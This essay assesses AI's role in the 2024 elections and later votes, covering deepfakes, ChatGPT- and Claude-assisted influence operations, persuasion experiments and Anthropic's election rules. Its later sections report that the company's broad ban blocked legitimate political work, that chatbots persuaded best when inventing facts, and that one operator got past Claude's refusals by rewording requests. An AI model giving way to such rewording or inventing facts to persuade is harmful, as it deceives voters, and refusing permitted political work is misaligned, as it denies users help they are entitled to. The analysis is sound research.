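Before Ghana's vote, the monitoring company NewsGuard found a network of 171 fake X accounts promoting Bawumia's party. Dimitriadis (2024), in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, reported that the accounts used ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 866* records this as an allegation. OpenAI did not mention these accounts in its study of Empowering Ghana, so there is no good reason to treat the two networks as one.

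OpenAI could see what people asked ChatGPT to do but not what they did with other models, and it had a commercial reason to emphasise how little the operators had achieved. American intelligence agencies had a wider view and reached a similar conclusion about foreign operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies, reported in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia had generated the most AI content about the American election, including text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to help write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used it to inflame American disputes but not, in the agencies' view, to try to influence the election's outcome.

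AI was helping these operations work faster and better, but the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them. An official called AI an "accelerant" in a briefing covered by Connecticut Public (2024). The same update attributes to Russia a staged video, made with an actor rather than AI, in which a woman accuses Harris of a hit-and-run. Two weeks before the vote, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) predicted more foreign posts, some made with AI, but reported no information that any foreign actor intended to compromise the running of the election.

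Clegg likewise wrote that covert networks on Meta's platforms had made only "incremental" gains from generative AI. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, later reviewed several well-known operations in *Cheap Tricks* and found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but the quality of their content remained low. These sources differ in what they could observe and what they had to gain, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But they could all describe only operations that someone had detected.

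### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, came first in the first round. The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. But it did not identify a particular deepfake or AI model, and the intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers.

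People can organise such a campaign without generative AI. The court's wording is consistent with AI having played some role, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI-made content overturned the election.

### Voter profiling

There is much less evidence about voter profiling. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the Turing Institute found that Chinese-linked accounts used online polls to gather demographic information about Americans, which could help target later messages. Microsoft had also seen Chinese-linked accounts ask their followers which presidential candidates they supported. Both methods can collect data for profiling, but these findings don't show that anyone used a language model to sort voters or write to them individually.

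A campaign can profile voters in a spreadsheet, and the voters see only an ordinary message. Researchers who search the news for deepfakes would be unlikely to find this profiling, so the shortage of recorded cases is weak evidence that it was rare.

### The tools, and Claude

The New Hampshire call and the Gou recording used fake voices. Makers of memes and sexual deepfakes used image or video tools. ChatGPT generated the text in the operations that OpenAI described in Iran, Rwanda and Ghana. The agencies did not name the models that generated the Russian and Iranian text in the intelligence assessment.

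These cases don't show whether anyone used Claude for similar work. Nearly half of IPIE's incidents had no known source, let alone a known model, and OpenAI could not trace text from a competitor's product. Anthropic was in the best position to know, but its 2024 election posts described no individual case. It later described an influence network that used Claude, but that alone does not connect Claude to any of the cases above.

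Amodei's point that Anthropic's ban could not bind others has better support. Anthropic prohibited candidates from building chatbots that posed as them, but a British candidate ran for Parliament with "AI Steve", a chatbot that recorded voters' questions and, with the help of volunteers, produced policy proposals. Stockwell counts it among the ways AI could enrich democracy, because the candidate wanted to use it to connect better with voters. International IDEA also found chatbots in the Brazilian and Mexican campaigns.

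### Uses that developers may not have expected

Anthropic's only forecast was that 2024 would bring uses of AI that developers had not anticipated. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) sorted the uses in two election trackers into types, including campaigning, defaming, disinforming and dissenting. Anthropic's rules already covered campaigning and disinformation, so a surprising example of either would be new in how AI was used, not in what it was used for.

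Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with a likeable AI-generated cartoon of himself. Indonesians voted on 14 February, two days before Anthropic published its forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the cartoon as a small step from older propaganda. A developer that banned political campaigning had already ruled out this kind of use.

Carr and Köhler describe how candidates in India and Pakistan used AI to produce audio and video messages. Pakistan had voted on 8 February. In India, the local branch of Modi's party had circulated altered videos before Delhi's 2020 election, in which the branch's leader appeared to speak English and Haryanvi, a regional language. Cheaper tools let more campaigns do this in 2024, but developers had ample time to anticipate it.

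In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters to deliver news that might have brought government retaliation against a human presenter. The Chinese-linked group active in Taiwan had used such presenters since at least February 2023, according to Microsoft. Using them to protect reporters was less predictable, and a company writing rules against abuse would have little reason to list it. Some developer may still have thought of it, but it is the most plausible match for Anthropic's forecast among these examples.

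## Why the effect was small, and how much credit safeguards deserve

AI-made content turned up in most of the countries that voted in 2024, but nobody has shown that it changed a national result. Safeguards may have prevented something worse, or people may have overestimated the danger. The danger may also be real but still to come, or observers may have missed part of the harm. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but Anthropic's safeguards deserve credit for the outcome only if they helped prevent harm.

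### Whether safeguards prevented harm

Frazier (2025) argued in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* that AI companies' measures and public policy had helped protect the American election. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thought Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further than other companies. He wanted lawmakers to make such measures compulsory.

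Frazier's evidence that malicious users had achieved little came from the companies' own reports. Those reports fit his argument, but they would look much the same if the attempts had been bound to fail anyway. He also acknowledged gaps. Anthropic tightened its rules nearly halfway through the year and did not use Clio until the American election. Deepfakes also spread widely despite the companies' efforts.

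Taiwan, Indonesia and India had all finished voting before Anthropic's revised rules took effect on 6 June, which allows a rough comparison with later elections. If new safeguards had been preventing a lot of misuse, the earlier elections should have seen more misuse of AI than the later ones. The Alan Turing Institute found the most AI disinformation in the American election, the last of those it studied. The United States is an unusually attractive target and the tools improved during the year, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the claim that safeguards prevented much misuse.

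The best figure in favour of prevention comes from OpenAI (2024), which estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five leading American politicians in the month before the vote. If only one in a hundred came from someone who meant to deceive, OpenAI would have stopped 2,500 fakes, more than ten times the 215 incidents that the IPIE researchers counted worldwide. However, those researchers counted cases that reached the press, and most of the 2,500 would probably have gone unnoticed.

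OpenAI did not report how many people made the requests or why they wanted the images. One person might have rephrased the same request ten times to make a joke for a group chat. OpenAI also could not see whether people went to another image generator after ChatGPT refused. In Ghana, the fake youth initiative kept publishing after OpenAI banned its operators, so losing access to one company's model does not necessarily end a campaign.

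Anthropic has a weaker claim to have prevented harm than OpenAI does. Claude could not make the voices and pictures in the best-known cases, but that product limit was unrelated to election policy. People who wanted text could use other models, including LLaMA, which Meta had released openly in 2023. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computer, where no company checks the requests.

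Anthropic's rules were not unusually strict either. In January 2024, a month before Anthropic's post, OpenAI already prohibited people from building campaigning applications or chatbots that posed as candidates. If Anthropic had dropped its election safeguards that year, some users' work would have been easier, but the documented deepfakes would probably have been the same.

### Whether people overestimated the danger

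In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that cheap production matters little because the hard part of misinformation is getting people to see it and believe it. People look for claims that fit what they already think and are less sceptical of them, so a crude fake can satisfy them, while people on the other side are unlikely to believe even a very good one. More fakes therefore mostly compete for the attention of the same committed partisans.

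If this is right, new tools should repeatedly cause alarm without a matching effect on voters. Kapoor and Narayanan list several such alarms: OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, people worried about deepfakes before the 2020 American election, and the release of LLaMA brought similar warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with LLaMA or any other language model.

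They think their argument fits best where politics is polarised, the race is close and the main parties can reach voters equally well. The argument doesn't cover false information about how to vote. Someone who asks a chatbot when registration closes has no partisan reason to doubt a wrong date, so the errors in Claude's answers could do harm even if political persuasion hardly works.

Simon and Altay draw on decades of research into campaigns, including a review by Kalla and Broockman (2017). The review pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and estimated an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Field experiments test real campaigning on voters, so they avoid many of the problems of surveys in which people read a message because a researcher asked them to.

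Two other experiments tested online advertising. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) followed an eight-month social media campaign that targeted 2 million persuadable voters and found small differences in turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or how favourably people viewed the candidates.

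The experiments, which found an average effect of zero, are the best evidence that a flood of AI-written adverts would have changed few votes. American campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to Simon and Altay, so voters were already hearing constantly from professional persuaders. But the average of zero applies to general elections, where most people can choose by party. The fake Biden call went out before a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party. The experiments also tested adverts, phone calls and visits, not chatbots, which can answer a voter's objections at any hour for almost no money.

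### Whether the effect is still to come

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, the Anthropic study that Dario Amodei discussed with Ezra Klein in April 2024, tested single written arguments. The researchers chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. People and several versions of Claude wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants, including the writers.

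Each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Human-written arguments scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin over those of Claude 3 Opus, then the newest model. This doesn't prove that the two were equally persuasive, and the human writers were not experts in persuasion. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point. Anthropic found that Claude was most persuasive when the researchers let it invent facts and sources.

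Anthropic had deliberately avoided the polarised subjects that dominate elections, and it did not measure whether anyone later acted differently. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) reports a larger experiment from the same spring, in which 25,982 Americans gave their views on one of ten policy issues. It found that making models bigger would soon add little to the persuasiveness of a single fixed message.

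Conversations with chatbots were more persuasive. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 vote. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for political adverts. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points.

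Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments published in *Science* the same month. Among people who initially opposed a position, the most persuasive chatbot shifted opinion by roughly 25 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Adapting the argument to the individual or using a larger model made less difference. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

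These results give some support to Klein's scenario, in which an AI argues with a voter for as long as it takes. They give less support to the scenario Stuart Russell and Senator Hawley discussed in 2023, in which the danger came from tailoring propaganda to each person's data. A chatbot with plenty of plausible facts may be able to persuade people without much data about them.

A campaign would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and unlike people who have agreed to take part in an experiment, they may just close the window. If a chatbot moves opponents by 4 points but only one in a hundred of them talks to it, the average shift among all opponents is 0.04 points. A few points on a scale of support also won't change a vote unless the person was already close to switching. Laboratory results this large are a good reason to expect political chatbots to have more effect in future,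 but they don't show that chatbots had much effect in 2024.

### What observers may have missed

AI-generated text is the material most likely to be missing from the record, because it gives readers little to check, especially after a person has edited it. A cloned voice is easier to detect because it can sound wrong, and the person it imitates can deny having spoken.

Later cases show how well AI-generated text can pass as genuine. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans in arguments about data centres. If the operators had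 used a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine.

If observers missed a great deal of this in 2024, investigators should keep finding operations from that year. They have found a few, including the one in Ghana, which OpenAI described in 2025. But a secret campaign has to reach people to influence them, and large audiences attract attention. OpenAI found that an elaborate Russian operation, built around a website of copied academic work, had reached relatively small audiences. Writing about a similar campaign, the Council on Foreign Relations said AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations. American intelligence officials had reached much the same conclusion in 2024.

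Loss of trust is harder to rule out. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Trump attempted this with his false claim about the crowd at a Harris rally. In an eight-country survey cited by Simon and Altay, 84 percent of respondents said they worried about fakes made with AI. The survey measured worry, which can come from news coverage as easily as from the fakes themselves. To show that AI had damaged trust, researchers would need to track people's confidence in elections over time and separate the effect of AI from other causes of decline.

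### The influence network that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, published on 23 April 2025, describes an operator who sold political influence to clients in several countries. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*, Anthropic detected the operation in March. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of the content went viral, but the operator was aiming for long-lasting contact, using moderate political messages.

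Claude wrote posts in each invented person's voice and decided when an account should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. The Hacker News (2025) reported at least four campaigns, whose aims included promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supporting political figures in Kenya. The accounts had instructions to reply with humour and sarcasm when real users accused them of being bots. Claude could not make pictures, but it helped the campaigns produce them by writing prompts for two popular image generators.

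Anthropic considered the use of Claude to direct the accounts especially novel. It had forecast this sort of surprise in February 2024, but its summary gives no start date for the network, so the case can't be counted as a 2024 event.

Readers can infer little from the roughly 100 election-related enforcement actions that Anthropic reported for 2024 about how many operators there were or how many people they reached. A ban on an operator could count as one action, the same as a warning to somebody who wanted a campaign leaflet. In a later case from Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which could produce 29 bans.

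The count may also have left out operations like this one. Anthropic describes its investigations team as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. Anthropic used Clio in the cases it reported in 2025, but it was not yet using Clio for election monitoring during most of the 2024 elections.

### The cost of the broad ban

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, replaced the ban on all lobbying and campaign content with narrower limits from 15 September. The new rules prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". Anthropic said the original ban had been appropriate because the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown. Users had since told it that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

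Anthropic did not say how many legitimate requests Claude refused, so nobody can quantify the harm to legitimate users. The safeguards' benefit also looks modest. According to Anthropic, most violations in election-related conversations in 2024 were campaigning, some of which would be acceptable under the newer rules. At least part of its enforcement may therefore have blocked activity the company later decided was harmless.

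A broad ban is at least easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister. An honest campaign might also ask for 50 tweets, but it would post them under its own name rather than through fake accounts, and Claude usually can't see how tweets are posted. This operator revealed the deception by telling Claude to make the posts look spontaneous, an instruction that a more careful operator would leave out.

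In early 2024, when nobody knew how persuasive these models would be or how campaigns would use them, a temporary ban was a reasonable precaution. But it hindered ordinary political work, and little evidence has emerged that it prevented any serious harm that a narrower ban would have missed.

### Elections since 2024

By 2026, Anthropic was finding larger operations. Its September report covers nine operations from countries including Russia, Iran, Turkey and Kenya. Russian state-media workers used Claude to help spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 parliamentary election. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages for audiences in the United States, Brazil and elsewhere.

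The Malaysian case is the clearest example of the voter profiling that Anthropic had tested for in 2024. Anthropic traced it to an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system used millions of voter records and included messages about race, religion and royalty. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts. Claude refused some requests, but the operator reworded them and kept building the system.

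Most of the nine operations still drew little or no genuine interest. Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in the lowest of six categories for reach, and the French and Malaysian ones in the second lowest. State broadcasters, which already had listeners and viewers, reached the widest audiences. Anthropic can't see much of what happens after material leaves Claude, so it may have underestimated some of the operations. The increase from one network to nine doesn't measure growth in the threat, because the company chose which cases to publish and had become better at finding them. The operations do show that people can now automate much more of the work.

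American campaigns used AI openly in the 2026 midterms. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) covered spending through 19 October and found that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns, which placed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) counted more than 200 ads and noted that no federal law regulated the use of AI in politics. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentioned defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

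The companies' safeguards still had gaps. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. Ahmed wrote that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Some would also still create fake election images.

If safeguards were the main reason AI had little effect in 2024, its effect should have been larger in 2026, when the tools were better and campaigns were spending heavily on them. Early evidence suggests it was not. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology after heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.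 But a party can lose badly and still gain some votes from its adverts, and nobody has yet compared similar voters who did and did not see them.

Anthropic recorded little misuse of its own product. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week, which would be roughly five conversations. That is too few for a precise rate, and the rules were looser than in 2024, so a lower rate would not prove that behaviour had improved. After the vote, its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) described misuse as rare.

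Far more people were asking Claude about politics for their own reasons. Anthropic found that on Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where a party label often offers little guidance. An error or slant in Claude's ordinary answers could influence these voters without any covert campaign.
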